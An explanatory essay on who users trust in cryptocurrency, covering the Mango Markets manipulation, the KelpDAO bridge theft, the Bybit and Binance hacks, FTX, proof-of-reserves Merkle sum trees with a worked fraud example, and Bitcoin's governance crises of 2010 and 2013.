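Mango Markets was an exchange run by smart contracts on the Solana blockchain. Users could borrow against their holdings, which the exchange valued using an oracle that averaged prices from three other exchanges. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg borrowed nearly everything Mango had to lend. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, sued him, and its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) describes how the scheme worked.

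Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts on Mango with $5 million in each, and traded with himself. He used one account to bet that the price of Mango's token, MNGO, would rise, and the other to bet that it would fall. Each bet covered more than 400 million tokens, worth about $19 million at the going price of four cents.

Then, on 11 October, Eisenberg bought MNGO on all three of the oracle's exchanges in less than half an hour. Few people traded the token, so fairly small purchases moved its price sharply. On one exchange, just over $75,000 bought about a million tokens and pushed the price from $0.04 to $0.45. On the other two it reached $0.13 and $0.91. Mango's own price rose to $0.54, which made the winning bet look worth more than $200 million, and Eisenberg borrowed $114 million against it. When the buying stopped, the price fell to about two cents and the collateral lost nearly all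 its value. The next day, Eisenberg offered to return about $51 million if Mango's token holders agreed not to pursue a criminal investigation and to treat the rest as a reward for finding a flaw.

According to the regulator, the oracle worked correctly and reported prices at which people were really trading. A median would have been $0.45, hardly better than the average of about $0.50, and extra honest reporters watching the same exchanges would have seen the same prices. The mistake was to assume that the collateral could be sold at the latest price. Averaging over a full day would have kept the reported price near five cents, even if the token had traded at $0.54 for the whole half hour. But a slow average is dangerous in a real crash, because lenders keep accepting collateral at yesterday's price. Mango could also have capped the amount anyone could borrow against such a thinly traded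 token.

Eisenberg called the scheme a legal trading strategy. Supporters of this view often say "code is law", meaning that people may do anything a program allows. A New York jury disagreed in 2024 and convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

In May 2025 the judge threw out all three verdicts, but the reasons give "code is law" less support than the result suggests. According to *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, the court found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price. It vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the crimes took place in New York, which left open the possibility of charges elsewhere. It acquitted him of wire fraud because it found too little evidence of a false statement. Mango had no rule against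 manipulation and no formal requirement to repay a loan. WilmerHale points out that what Mango's software allowed did not settle whether the purchases on the other exchanges were lawful.

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes their argument that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also argued that people controlled the software and could pause it, as they did in response to Eisenberg's scheme. If so, a loan from Mango was much like a loan from a bank that uses a computer to approve applications.

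### Polymarket and the Ukrainian minerals deal

Disputes on Polymarket, a website where people bet on news events, are often about what happened, whereas nobody seriously disputed what MNGO had traded for. A winning share pays $1, so somebody has to decide which side won. For many questions, Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. If nobody objects within a couple of hours, the answer stands. Repeated objections send the question to a vote by holders of UMA's token.

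On Polymarket, traders bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. UMA's voters settled the question as "yes" in late March, though the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Critics traced around five million of the voting tokens, roughly a quarter of the total, to one holder with three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result wasn't what its users had expected but refused refunds because, in its view, the market had not malfunctioned.

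This may not have been an attack. The large holder cast only a quarter of the votes, so many other voters must have chosen "yes" too. Some may have thought that public statements about a coming deal amounted to an agreement. Others may have followed the large holder to avoid losing tokens, which UMA takes from voters on the losing side. A trader who had lost money couldn't tell these motives apart from the vote count.

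Honest voters can also disagree about what a word means. In July 2025 UMA's voters ruled that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not worn a suit by the end of June, although several news organisations had described his outfit at a NATO summit as one. Trading in that market exceeded $200 million, which overstates the amount at stake because the same shares can change hands many times. A larger or more honest electorate would still have had to decide what counts as a suit. UMA later let only approved users propose answers for Polymarket, which should reduce careless proposals, but token holders still decide disputes.

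### The KelpDAO theft

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have staked. KelpDAO's bridge held rsETH in a contract on Ethereum and released it when the contract received a report that somebody had given up matching tokens on another blockchain. KelpDAO built the bridge with LayerZero's software and required a signature from only one verifier, which LayerZero ran. On 18 April 2026, thieves used a forged report to take 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

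LayerZero traced the theft to early March, when the attackers tricked one of its developers and gained access to some of the company's systems. They later tampered with two of the servers that the verifier used to read the other blockchain. The servers then gave the verifier a record of a transfer that had never happened, but kept giving correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so staff who relied on those tools saw no sign of a problem.

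The verifier also used servers run by outside companies, and these still had the right data. The attackers flooded them with traffic until they stopped responding, so the verifier fell back on the two corrupted servers and signed the false report. The contract on Ethereum released the tokens about an hour after the flood began. Mandiant and CrowdStrike, the security firms LayerZero hired, blamed North Korea.

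The contract worked as designed. It checked the signature against a list of authorised keys, and the signature was valid because the attackers had tricked the verifier into signing, so they didn't need to steal its keys. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) found no bug in the code on the blockchain. The verifier's rule of waiting for enough later blocks didn't help, because the transfer the attackers had invented already appeared to be final. Anyone running a full node on the other blockchain could have seen that the transfer didn't exist, but they had no role in approving transfers on the bridge.

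OpenZeppelin's *Lessons From KelpDAO Hack* separates the risk of faulty code from the risk of faulty operation, which ordinary code audits don't cover. This is a fair but incomplete defence of the auditors, because the number of verifiers that Kelp required was public on the blockchain. A reviewer who looked at it could have seen that one false signature would be enough to empty the bridge.

The losses spread beyond the bridge when the thieves deposited stolen rsETH in Aave, a lending service run by smart contracts. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that Aave faced an estimated $124 million to $230 million of bad debt. A rescue fund raised more than $300 million. LayerZero gave 5,000 ether and lent Aave another 5,000, and voters on the Arbitrum blockchain agreed to release 30,766 frozen ether to the recovery effort.

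Kelp says that LayerZero's verifier signed two more forged transfers worth over $100 million, and that Kelp blocked them by pausing its contracts, as yyctrader reports in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. LayerZero reported that no other transactions were compromised. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless LayerZero counted only transfers that went through.

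### Who chose the single verifier?

The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) held Kelp responsible. It said that LayerZero had always recommended several verifiers and that Kelp had chosen one despite this advice. It also said that the protocol had worked "exactly as intended" and that the theft had not spread to any other application. The last claim may have been true of applications built on LayerZero, but the theft also hurt lenders on Aave.

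Kelp replied on 20 April that a single verifier was the default in LayerZero's documentation. Unchained's *Kelp DAO Disputes LayerZero's Account of the $290 Million Exploit* reports that Kelp also said LayerZero had never specifically advised it to change the setting, although the two teams had shared a communications channel since January 2024.

In early May Kelp accused LayerZero of having approved the arrangement and published screenshots of messages in which, it said, a LayerZero employee had done so. Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup* also reports Kelp's claim that the two teams had reviewed the setting in eight meetings over about two and a half years. Kelp cited public data showing that about 47 per cent of 2,665 active applications on LayerZero used one verifier and 45 per cent used two.

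LayerZero denied that Kelp had used a default. In a statement carried by cryptonewz (2026), it said that almost all its defaults required several verifiers, and that where a template listed only one, that verifier was a dummy that rejected every message until the developer chose a real one. It said Kelp had started with several verifiers and then "manually downgraded" to one. In its full report of 18 May, LayerZero repeated that Kelp had downgraded, specifying that it had gone from two required verifiers to one. Kelp maintained that LayerZero had approved the change, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*.

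Both sides could be right, since Kelp may have reduced the number of verifiers and LayerZero's staff may have told it that this was fine. The first claim should be checkable, because changes to the setting happen on the blockchain. The second depends on private conversations and on screenshots that one party selected. Kelp's figure of 47 per cent is damaging for LayerZero because it shows that single verifiers were common, but it doesn't show that they were the default.

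LayerZero could also have refused to act as the only verifier. It says it used to sign for whatever arrangement an application's developers chose. Its bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report flaws, excluded single-verifier settings. Otherwise, somebody could have set up an application, appointed themselves its only verifier and claimed a reward. The exclusion was sensible, but it gave people less reason to look for the weakness the thieves used.

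On 8 May LayerZero apologised for communicating badly and, as The Block reported, admitted that it had been wrong to let its verifier be the only one checking high-value transfers. The company said it had not kept track of what the verifier was protecting. It began changing its defaults to at least five verifiers where possible, and three on blockchains with only three available. By then Kelp had announced that it would move rsETH to a rival system run by Chainlink.

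LayerZero's verifier no longer signs when it is the only verifier required. It must also compare data from several independent sources, with different providers, hosting companies and locations. These changes apply only to LayerZero's own service. The contracts on the blockchain have not changed and will still accept a single verifier if an application's developers choose one from another company.

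## Do users check for themselves, or rely on companies?

A full node would have exposed the fake transfer used to rob KelpDAO, but most people who own cryptocurrency don't run one. They rely on companies to hold their coins, to read the blockchain through hosted nodes, or both. Many people who guard their own keys still check their balance through someone else's server.

### Nodes and owners

Bitcoin should be the best case for users checking for themselves, because its full nodes run on ordinary computers. Bitnodes' *Network Snapshot* (2026) lists 25,191 reachable nodes, which accept connections from strangers, on 23 February 2026. A crawl in mid-July, described in *unreachable addresses in bitcoin getaddr responses* (2026), reached 21,837. AI models had rewritten most of the crawler's code, which was not fully reviewed, and the write-up warns readers not to trust the data too much. Better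 numbers are hard to find. According to Protos' *Bitcoin node counters go dark following Bitnodes expiry* (2026), Bitnodes, a popular measure of Bitcoin's decentralisation that a single developer had run since 2013, disappeared when its domain name expired on 3 May.

Many other nodes sit behind home routers and accept no incoming connections. A rough estimate that Bitnodes used to publish implies about 50,000 nodes in total, including these hidden ones. Measurements from 2018 to 2022 suggest that hidden nodes outnumber reachable ones by at least three to one, which would put the total closer to 100,000.

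The number of owners is even less certain. The exchange Crypto.com, which has an interest in making the market look big, estimated that 337 million people owned some bitcoin at the end of 2024. Even if the true figure were a third of that, and the higher estimate of nodes were right, there would be more than a thousand owners for every node.

Defenders of Bitcoin reply that not everyone has to check. If tens of thousands of computers reject an invalid block, other people learn of it, and those who checked nothing benefit too. This is a good reply for facts on the public record, but it doesn't help someone whose coins exist only as an entry in a company's private accounts.

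In late 2025, analytics companies estimated that exchanges held between 2.5 and 3 million bitcoins, based partly on guesses about who owns which address. American investment funds held about 1.3 million more, bringing the total to roughly a fifth of all bitcoins. The share of users who rely on companies is probably larger, since early owners and large investors often hold their own keys. Binance, the largest exchange, reported more than 300 million registered users by the end of 2025.

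When Binance reopened withdrawals after the theft of October 2026, customers took out a net $4.72 billion, about 3 per cent of the assets on the platform, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026). That implies the company held about $157 billion. Basis Desk's *Binance Covers $6.3B Exploit, Awaits ZK Reserves Proof* (2026) puts the total value of all cryptocurrencies at $2.34 trillion in mid-November, so Binance's share was around 7 per cent.

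### Why people delegate

Nobody can reset a lost private key. In 2017 the analytics company Chainalysis estimated that between 2.8 and 3.8 million bitcoins were permanently lost, about a fifth of those in existence. James Howells, a Welsh IT worker, lost a drive with the keys to about 8,000 coins in 2013 and spent more than a decade seeking permission to dig up the landfill where he believed it was. At November 2026 prices, the coins would be worth about half a billion dollars. People who think they are more likely to lose a key than an exchange is to fail have a sensible reason to use the exchange.

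Running a full node takes about a terabyte of storage, a long first download and a computer that stays connected. Someone who owns $200 of bitcoin gets very little in return. The frauds that a full node detects are rare, partly because other people run full nodes.

People also rely on companies when they buy coins with ordinary money. A blockchain can't receive a bank transfer, so buyers usually pay an exchange for their coins, and the easiest thing is to leave the coins there. Since January 2024, Americans have also been able to buy shares in bitcoin funds through a normal brokerage account. These investors have no keys. Most of the fund managers don't have them either, because eight of the first eleven funds hired the same company, Coinbase, to hold their coins.

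### Marlinspike's objection

Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who created the messaging app Signal, argued in his January 2022 essay *My first impressions of web3* that people don't want to run their own servers and never will. ("Web3" was its supporters' name for a web built on blockchains.) A phone or a web browser can't act as a full node, so applications have to get blockchain data from somebody else's computer. He found that nearly all of them got it from one of two companies, Infura and Alchemy. He was more surprised that wallets did nothing to check the data. If either company had sent a false balance, the wallet would have displayed it.

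Marlinspike tested this with an NFT, a token that supposedly represents a picture. The token contained only a web address for the picture, so he set up his server to return different images depending on where the request came from. The marketplaces OpenSea and Rarible each showed a different abstract design, while a buyer's wallet would show a pile of excrement. After a few days OpenSea removed the token from its site. The blockchain still recorded Marlinspike as the owner, but the token also vanished from his wallet, because the wallet software got its list of his tokens from OpenSea.

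Hosted nodes have also failed by accident. In November 2020 a fault at Infura, which was running outdated software, led several exchanges to suspend ether withdrawals. In March 2022 Infura mistakenly cut off some users in Venezuela while adjusting its settings to comply with sanctions. Ethereum kept running both times, but affected users who relied solely on Infura could not reach it.

Buterin and other defenders of Ethereum answered that blockchains already allowed something better, but the software for it was missing. A *light client* is a small program that checks proofs instead of replaying every transaction. About every 27 hours, Ethereum's protocol randomly picks 512 validators to sign each new block header. The light client starts from a recent header that it accepts as genuine and confirms that at least two-thirds of the 512 have signed a newer one. It then requests a balance from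 any hosted node, along with a Merkle proof connecting the balance to that newer header. The company that runs the node can't make up the balance, though it can refuse to answer.

This method requires little data. Each validator's public key takes up 48 bytes, so a new set of 512 comes to about 25 kilobytes a day, less than a small photograph. It is also hard to cheat by luck, since an attacker with half of all the staked ether would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting two-thirds of the places in a given draw. Helios, a light client that the investment firm a16z released in late 2022, works this way and starts within seconds.

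A light client gives weaker assurance than a full node, however. Like Bitcoin's header-only wallets, it relies on others to enforce the rules, in this case the 512 validators, and Ethereum doesn't destroy their deposits if they sign a false header. Proofs are also better at confirming an answer than at showing that it is complete. A server can leave one of a user's tokens off a list without giving any answer that can be proved false. The server's operator can also still see which accounts the user asks about.

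The defenders were right about the technology, but Marlinspike has so far been right about behaviour. Years after his experiment, MetaMask, the wallet he used, was still sending its requests to Infura by default. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Marlinspike wanted designers to accept that people won't run servers and to use cryptography so that users need not trust the people who do. A light client built into the wallet removes much of the need for that trust.

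### Bybit: a false description on the screen

Even careful people who hold their own keys need software to show them what they are signing. On 21 February 2025, staff at Bybit, a large exchange based in Dubai, tried to move some ether from a *cold wallet*, whose keys stay offline, to a wallet they used for daily withdrawals. The cold wallet was a multisignature contract, so several people had to approve the transfer, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou. Each saw the expected amount and destination on a web page run by Safe, the maker of the wallet software. But the transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the thieves had written. The thieves then took about 401,000 ether, worth nearly $1.5 billion.

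The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe and altered the web page so that it misdescribed only Bybit's transactions. The signers could still have noticed the change on the devices that stored their keys, but those devices showed the transaction as technical data that hardly anyone can read. Approving a transaction without being able to read it is called *blind signing*.

The multisignature did not protect against a false description that reached every signer from the same source, and adding signers who looked at the same page would not have helped. A program on a separate computer, written by someone else, could have decoded the transaction and exposed the change. The failure was partly that people skipped this kind of check, but it is hard to blame them entirely, because they did look, and their tool showed them false information about that one transaction.

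### Mt. Gox and FTX

Unlike customers of earlier exchanges, Bybit's customers lost nothing, because the company replaced the ether within three days, largely with help from other firms.

Mt. Gox, a company in Tokyo, handled around 70 per cent of all bitcoin trading at its peak in 2013. It filed for bankruptcy in February 2014 and reported the loss of about 850,000 coins, most of which belonged to customers. It later found 200,000 of them in an old wallet. Thieves had been taking coins since 2011, while the website kept showing customers their full balances. The main repayments to creditors in coins began in 2024.

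The losses at FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, came mainly from insiders. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading company called Alameda Research, and FTX let Alameda spend customers' deposits. FTX's software normally stopped accounts from falling below zero, but programmers had exempted Alameda's account and raised its credit limit to $65 billion. Customers were left about $8 billion short. John Ray, who managed FTX through its bankruptcy, told the court that when the exchange filed, it held 105 bitcoins but owed nearly 100,000. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

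A full node would not have warned the customers of either exchange, because the promises to them were in the companies' own databases.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. Deutscher (2026), in *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist*, notes that this was more than four times the previous record, a theft from Bybit. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor for both thefts, and North Korea denied robbing Binance.

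The thieves got into Binance's systems through its staff. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the thieves had already learned who worked with whom. In September someone posing as an employer approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and sent a coding test that contained malware. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) takes both episodes from the company's own incident report. On 20 October the thieves used the second engineer's infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach two colleagues' machines. On one of them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), they found a credential for deploying software on the company's systems.

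Nine days later they used stolen credentials to send requests to the internal service that signs transactions for Binance's *hot wallets*, which stay connected to the internet. These requests bypassed the usual withdrawal process and its approvals. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent out 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency used mainly for payments. Binance's staff received an alert after the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, and began to investigate. The attackers then took $1.4 billion in bitcoin. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the company lost time because it had to devise a procedure for revoking the access during the attack.

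Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, said the company had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. If none had, the thieves obtained valid signatures without stealing a key, as KelpDAO's thieves did. Bybit's signers at least had a screen to check, though it misled them, whereas the thieves at Binance found a route that required nobody's approval. A security executive quoted by Deutscher suggested that companies ask whether a single machine can reach their critical systems without passing a second control.

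The same update promised that Binance would cover every loss. Other companies froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, which left roughly $3.5 billion that customers might have lost without that promise. Binance's emergency fund, SAFU, had held around $1 billion. On 31 October, Binance (2026) said it was also drawing on its corporate treasury and on a fund that normally covers losses in its futures business. *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) reported in early December that customers had their money back and that the emergency fund held about $500 million.

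Binance's customers relied on the company to keep their coins safe. It failed, but it repaid them because it was rich and wanted to stay in business. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) praises its handling of the crisis as a masterclass. The praise seems fair as far as the customers' money is concerned, but most other exchanges could not do the same because they could not find several billion dollars in a fortnight.

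### A proof of reserves, worked through

After FTX collapsed, many exchanges began publishing a *proof of reserves*, which is meant to show that an exchange has at least as many coins as it owes customers. The usual method is a *Merkle sum tree*, which is like the tree of hashes in a Bitcoin block except that each entry also includes an amount.

An exchange might have four customers: Ann with 5 coins, Ben with 3, Carla with 8 and Dev with 4. The exchange hashes each customer's identifier and balance together with a random number, so that outsiders can't guess the contents. It then combines Ann's and Ben's entries into a new hash labelled with their total, 5 + 3 = 8, and Carla's and Dev's into another labelled 8 + 4 = 12. Combining those two gives the root, with a total of 20. Each new hash covers the two hashes and two amounts beneath it. The exchange publishes the root.

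Ben can now check that the total includes him. The exchange sends him Ann's hash with her amount, 5, and the hash for Carla and Dev with their combined amount, 12. He adds 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 + 12 = 20, recomputes the hashes, and compares the result with the published root. With a million customers, he would need only about 20 steps. The exchange then shows that it controls addresses with 20 coins, for example by signing a message with the keys to those addresses. It owes 20 and has 20, so it reports a reserve ratio of 100 per cent.

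Suppose the exchange leaves Carla out. The root shows only 12, and she can't find a path from her balance to it. But this works only if she looks. If each omitted customer checks with probability p, independently of the others, and the exchange omits k of them, somebody notices with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1 per cent of customers check, an exchange that omits 500 accounts has a 99 per cent chance of being discovered, while one that omits a single very large account has a 1 per cent chance. The real risk would be lower than the formula gives, because a dishonest exchange knows which customers haven't logged in for years and can omit their accounts.

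### A hidden loan and a negative customer

Now suppose the exchange lost 10 coins last year and borrowed 10 from another company to fill the gap. It still has 20 coins and still owes its four customers 20. All four can confirm their balances, and anyone can confirm that the coins are on the blockchain. But the exchange also owes the lender 10, which the tree leaves out because the lender isn't a customer. Its debts therefore come to 30, and it is insolvent unless it has other assets worth 10 coins. If it repays the loan the day after the snapshot, it will have 10 coins left for customers who are owed 20.

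The exchange can also falsify the tree itself. Suppose it has only 10 coins and doesn't borrow. It invents a customer with a balance of −10, places that account beside Carla and Dev, and fills the empty places with zeros. The total at the root is then 20 − 10 = 10, which matches the coins. The table lists what each real customer would receive.

| Customer | Own balance | Amounts the exchange supplies | Total |
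|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 3, 0, 2 | 10 |
| Ben | 3 | 5, 0, 2 | 10 |
| Carla | 8 | 4, −10, 8 | 10 |
| Dev | 4 | 8, −10, 8 | 10 |

Ann and Ben see nothing odd, because their lists show the other half of the tree only as a total of 2, which is the sum of Carla's 8, Dev's 4 and the −10. Only Carla and Dev would see a negative number, so the exchange won't be caught if neither of them checks. Alameda's account at FTX really was negative, by billions of dollars. If FTX had published a tree that added up all the balances, Alameda's debt would have cancelled much of what FTX owed everybody else.

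An exchange can use a zero-knowledge proof to rule out negative balances in every account, including those whose owners never check. It proves that each balance in the tree lies between zero and some large maximum, and that the balances add up to the published total, without revealing any of them. To do this, it writes each balance in binary, say with 64 digits, and proves two facts. Each digit b satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and the digits, multiplied by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, add up to the balance. A balance of 5, for example, is 4 + 1. These proofs use arithmetic that wraps around at a huge prime, so −10 becomes that prime minus 10, which is about 77 decimal digits long. That number is too large to write with 64 binary digits, so the exchange can't complete the proof.

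There is a gain in privacy as well. With the plain tree, Ben learned that a neighbouring account had 5 coins.

Binance has used zero-knowledge proofs since February 2023. Its version is a little more complicated because customers can borrow one coin against others. It allows a negative balance in a single coin but proves that no account has a negative total value, so the proof depends on the prices Binance uses. Neither version can prove that the list of customers is complete, so customers still have to check that they are on it, and neither provides any information about the lender.

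In March 2023 the PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees company auditors, also warned investors to be extremely cautious about relying on proof-of-reserve reports, which it said are not audits. It said the reports cover a single moment and don't show whether the company borrowed the assets, what else it owes, or what happens to the assets afterwards. They also don't assess the company's internal controls, and there is no common standard for the accountants' work. The accounting firm Mazars, which had reported on Binance's bitcoin, had already stopped doing such work for crypto companies in December 2022.

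The warning was right, though audits are not a complete answer either, since accounting firms had audited FTX's figures for 2021. A proof of reserves would have been awkward for FTX, which had 105 bitcoins on hand. It would have had to borrow almost 100,000, leave most of its customers out of the proof, or stop publishing. Checks like these make crude fraud much harder, but they do far less against a company that can borrow the missing assets from a cooperative lender.

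### What Binance's proofs showed

Binance published snapshots regularly before the theft, and they usually showed slightly more coins than customers were owed. They may all have been accurate. In September malware was already running on an engineer's computer, but an accurate snapshot taken the next day would have looked no different, because the proof covers balances and not who can reach the signing service.

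The snapshot of 31 October, two days after the theft, covered ten tokens, and Binance reported that all ten were fully backed. It also disclosed that it had so far replaced 90 per cent of the stolen value and that the missing 10 per cent consisted of tokens outside those ten. A reader who saw only the ratios could have wrongly concluded that nothing was missing.

Whale Alert's *Binance proof-of-reserves shows USDT holdings down 7.95%* (2026) reports that customers' holdings of USDT, the largest stablecoin, fell by 7.95 per cent between consecutive Binance snapshots, from about 32 billion tokens to 29.48 billion. This is a fall in what Binance owed and does not by itself show whether Binance could pay, although Whale Alert treats it as bad news.

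The proofs were also slow to arrive when customers badly wanted them. The computation for ten tokens takes 40 to 50 hours. By 5 November Binance had widened the snapshot to 44 tokens, but *Binance Has Replaced 98% of the Hacked Coins* (Daodu, 2026) pointed out that the public could not yet check it. On 12 November the company announced that it had replaced everything. Basis Desk gives the ratios published the next day as 100.05 per cent for bitcoin, 100.02 for ether and 104.34 for USDT, with the proof for individual customers still running. The USDT total included about 307 million tokens held by outside custodians, so customers had to rely on those companies too.

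None of this shows where the replacement coins came from. Daodu complains that Binance didn't disclose how it had divided the cost among its funds or which assets it had used. Roberts guessed that Binance might arrange one or two short-term loans. There is no evidence that it did, and a company of its size could well have paid from its own money. But if it had borrowed the coins, the ratios would have been the same. Bybit openly borrowed after a theft and then passed an outside firm's check of its reserves.

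Customers had one other test, which was to withdraw their coins. Once coins reach a wallet whose keys the customer holds, a full node can confirm them. EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026) reports that by 26 November Binance had restored withdrawals, except on a few networks under maintenance. Customers withdrew 3 per cent of assets without trouble in the first days, which was good evidence that Binance could pay that share but much weaker evidence that it could pay the remaining 97 per cent.

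## Who decides what the software does?

Customers who withdraw their coins from an exchange and run a full node still depend on whoever wrote the node's rules. A node checks blocks against its code, and the code can differ from what everybody believes the rules are. Until 2014 this was true even of Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins. After 64 halvings of the block reward, in about 2265, the software's calculation would have wrapped around on many computers and the reward would have jumped from zero back to 50 coins. Learn Bitcoin credits the fix to a developer known as ditto-b, who submitted it in March 2014, five years after the code became public.

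Most users can't read the code. They can check that the program they downloaded matches the published version, but they rely on others to know whether that version does what it should. In *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution*, Notland, Nowostawski and Li (2023) examined 34 rule changes in Bitcoin and its offshoot Bitcoin Cash. They conclude that only developers can judge whether a change is sound, while miners, node operators and users speculate about its effects.

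### From proposal to rule

Someone who wants to change Bitcoin's rules usually raises the idea on the developers' mailing list and then writes a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, or BIP. The code goes to the public repository of Bitcoin Core, where anyone can test it and comment. Only about half a dozen maintainers can merge it, and by custom they wait until other reviewers agree. Several people then compile the release separately and compare the results to catch tampering. Bitcoin Core doesn't update itself, so every node operator decides whether to install the new version.

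Most of Bitcoin's rule changes are *soft forks*, which make the rules stricter, so old software still accepts the new blocks. Miners mark their blocks to signal that they are ready, and the change takes effect when enough blocks are marked. The threshold was 55 per cent in 2012 and later usually 95 per cent. Exchanges and merchants also influence the rules, because they choose which coins to accept as bitcoin.

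Ethereum changes more often, mostly by hard fork. Several teams maintain separate versions of the node software, and they discuss proposals in regular public calls. Once they agree, each team writes its own code, tries it on test networks and releases it with a common activation date. No team can change the rules alone, but somebody has to coordinate the teams. *The Ethereum Foundation's Vision* (Miyaguchi and Buterin, 2025) listed this coordination among the jobs that only the foundation, a non-profit that funds much of the development, could do at the time.

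Azouvi, Maller and Meiklejohn (2018), in *Egalitarian Society or Benevolent Dictatorship*, counted the contributors to the code and discussions of Bitcoin, Ethereum and two programming languages, Rust and Clojure. A handful of people usually accounted for most of the discussion, in the cryptocurrencies and the languages alike. Contributions to formal proposals may be even more concentrated. *Taxonomy of Centralization in Public Blockchain Systems* (2020), a literature review, describes data from 2018 in which Buterin alone made the vast majority of contributions to Ethereum's proposals.

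So blockchains look like ordinary open-source projects in this respect. But a programmer who dislikes a new version of Rust can keep using the old one, whereas money is useful only if other people follow the same rules. And the counts measure who writes, not who can get a rule adopted.

### What limits the developers

Miners and users have refused changes that leading developers wanted. In early 2012 the operator of Deepbit, a mining pool with about a third of Bitcoin's computing power, declined to be the first to adopt a new type of payment. He complained of three messages about new bugs in two days and said he didn't like running beta tests with real money. The developers postponed the change from February to April.

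A bigger fight came in 2017 over SegWit, a change to the way blocks store signatures that also made room for more payments. Bitcoin Core's developers had proposed it, but for months too few miners signalled support. Some users and outside developers then released software that would reject blocks from any miner who didn't signal by 1 August. Pieter Wuille, SegWit's main author, called this unnecessarily risky. The miners gave in, and SegWit took effect on 24 August. By then, opponents who wanted larger blocks had left to start Bitcoin Cash. Core's developers had failed to get the change adopted by the normal route, and they couldn't stop other people from using a method they disliked.

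Notland and colleagues infer that the concentration of developers has had no noticeable effect on how widely decision-making power is spread, which seems too strong. Refusing a change is much easier than writing an alternative, so the people who write most of the proposals also decide what everybody else gets to vote on. In an emergency, everybody else also has little time to refuse a change.

### August 2010: 184 billion bitcoins

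On 15 August 2010, at about 17:05 UTC, a miner added a block containing a payment of 184 billion bitcoins, nearly 9,000 times the intended supply. Nodes checked the block and accepted it.

The software stores amounts as whole numbers of hundred-millionths of a coin, and the largest amount it could hold was about 92,233,720,368.548 coins. The payment had two outputs of 92,233,720,368.54277039 coins, each just under that limit. Their sum exceeded the limit and wrapped around to −0.00997538. The payment therefore passed the code's checks that neither output was negative and that the total was no more than the half a coin going in. The miner collected an extra hundredth of a coin, because the software treats the difference between inputs and outputs as a fee.

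About an hour later, the developer Jeff Garzik asked on a forum about the "strange block", as Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010) records. Nakamoto warned users not to trust any transaction made since then. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*, a corrected version of the software came out within five hours of the discovery. It rejected such overflows and any output of more than 21 million coins.

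Miners who installed the new software built a new chain from the last good block, while others kept extending the bad one. The new chain became the longer one at 08:20 the next morning, according to Learn Bitcoin, so even nodes running the old software switched to it. The switch erased 53 blocks and the 184 billion coins.

The nodes had applied their code correctly, so their checks gave no protection against a mistake in the code. Garzik caught the mistake because he knew what the rules were supposed to be.

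### March 2013: 39 minutes in a chat room

By 2013 Nakamoto had left, and a group of developers had taken over. Their new version 0.8 replaced the software's database. The old database could handle only a limited amount of data at once, and nobody had thought of that limit as one of Bitcoin's rules. On 11 March 2013 a miner produced a large block that nodes running version 0.8 accepted and many older nodes rejected, and the chain split in two.

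In Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructs the response from the developers' chat log. At 23:06 the developer Luke Dashjr suggested that the network had split by accident. The obvious remedy was to tell everyone to upgrade to version 0.8, which about two-thirds of the computing power already used. The lead developer, Gavin Andresen, objected to going back to the earlier version because "majority hashpower wins" was the first rule of Bitcoin.

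Dashjr pointed out that nodes running 0.8 would accept the older nodes' chain if it became the longer one, but the older nodes would never accept the 0.8 chain. Returning to the older version would therefore put everyone back on one chain within hours, while staying with 0.8 would cut off every merchant and exchange with old software, including Mt. Gox, the largest exchange, until they upgraded.

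The operator of BTC Guild, a pool with between 20 and 30 per cent of all the computing power, happened to be in the chat room. At 23:43 the operator offered to give the old version a majority "single handedly". By 23:45, 39 minutes after Dashjr's first message, the leading developers had agreed. At 00:07 Andresen used a key that only a few developers had to send every node an alert telling miners to stop using 0.8.

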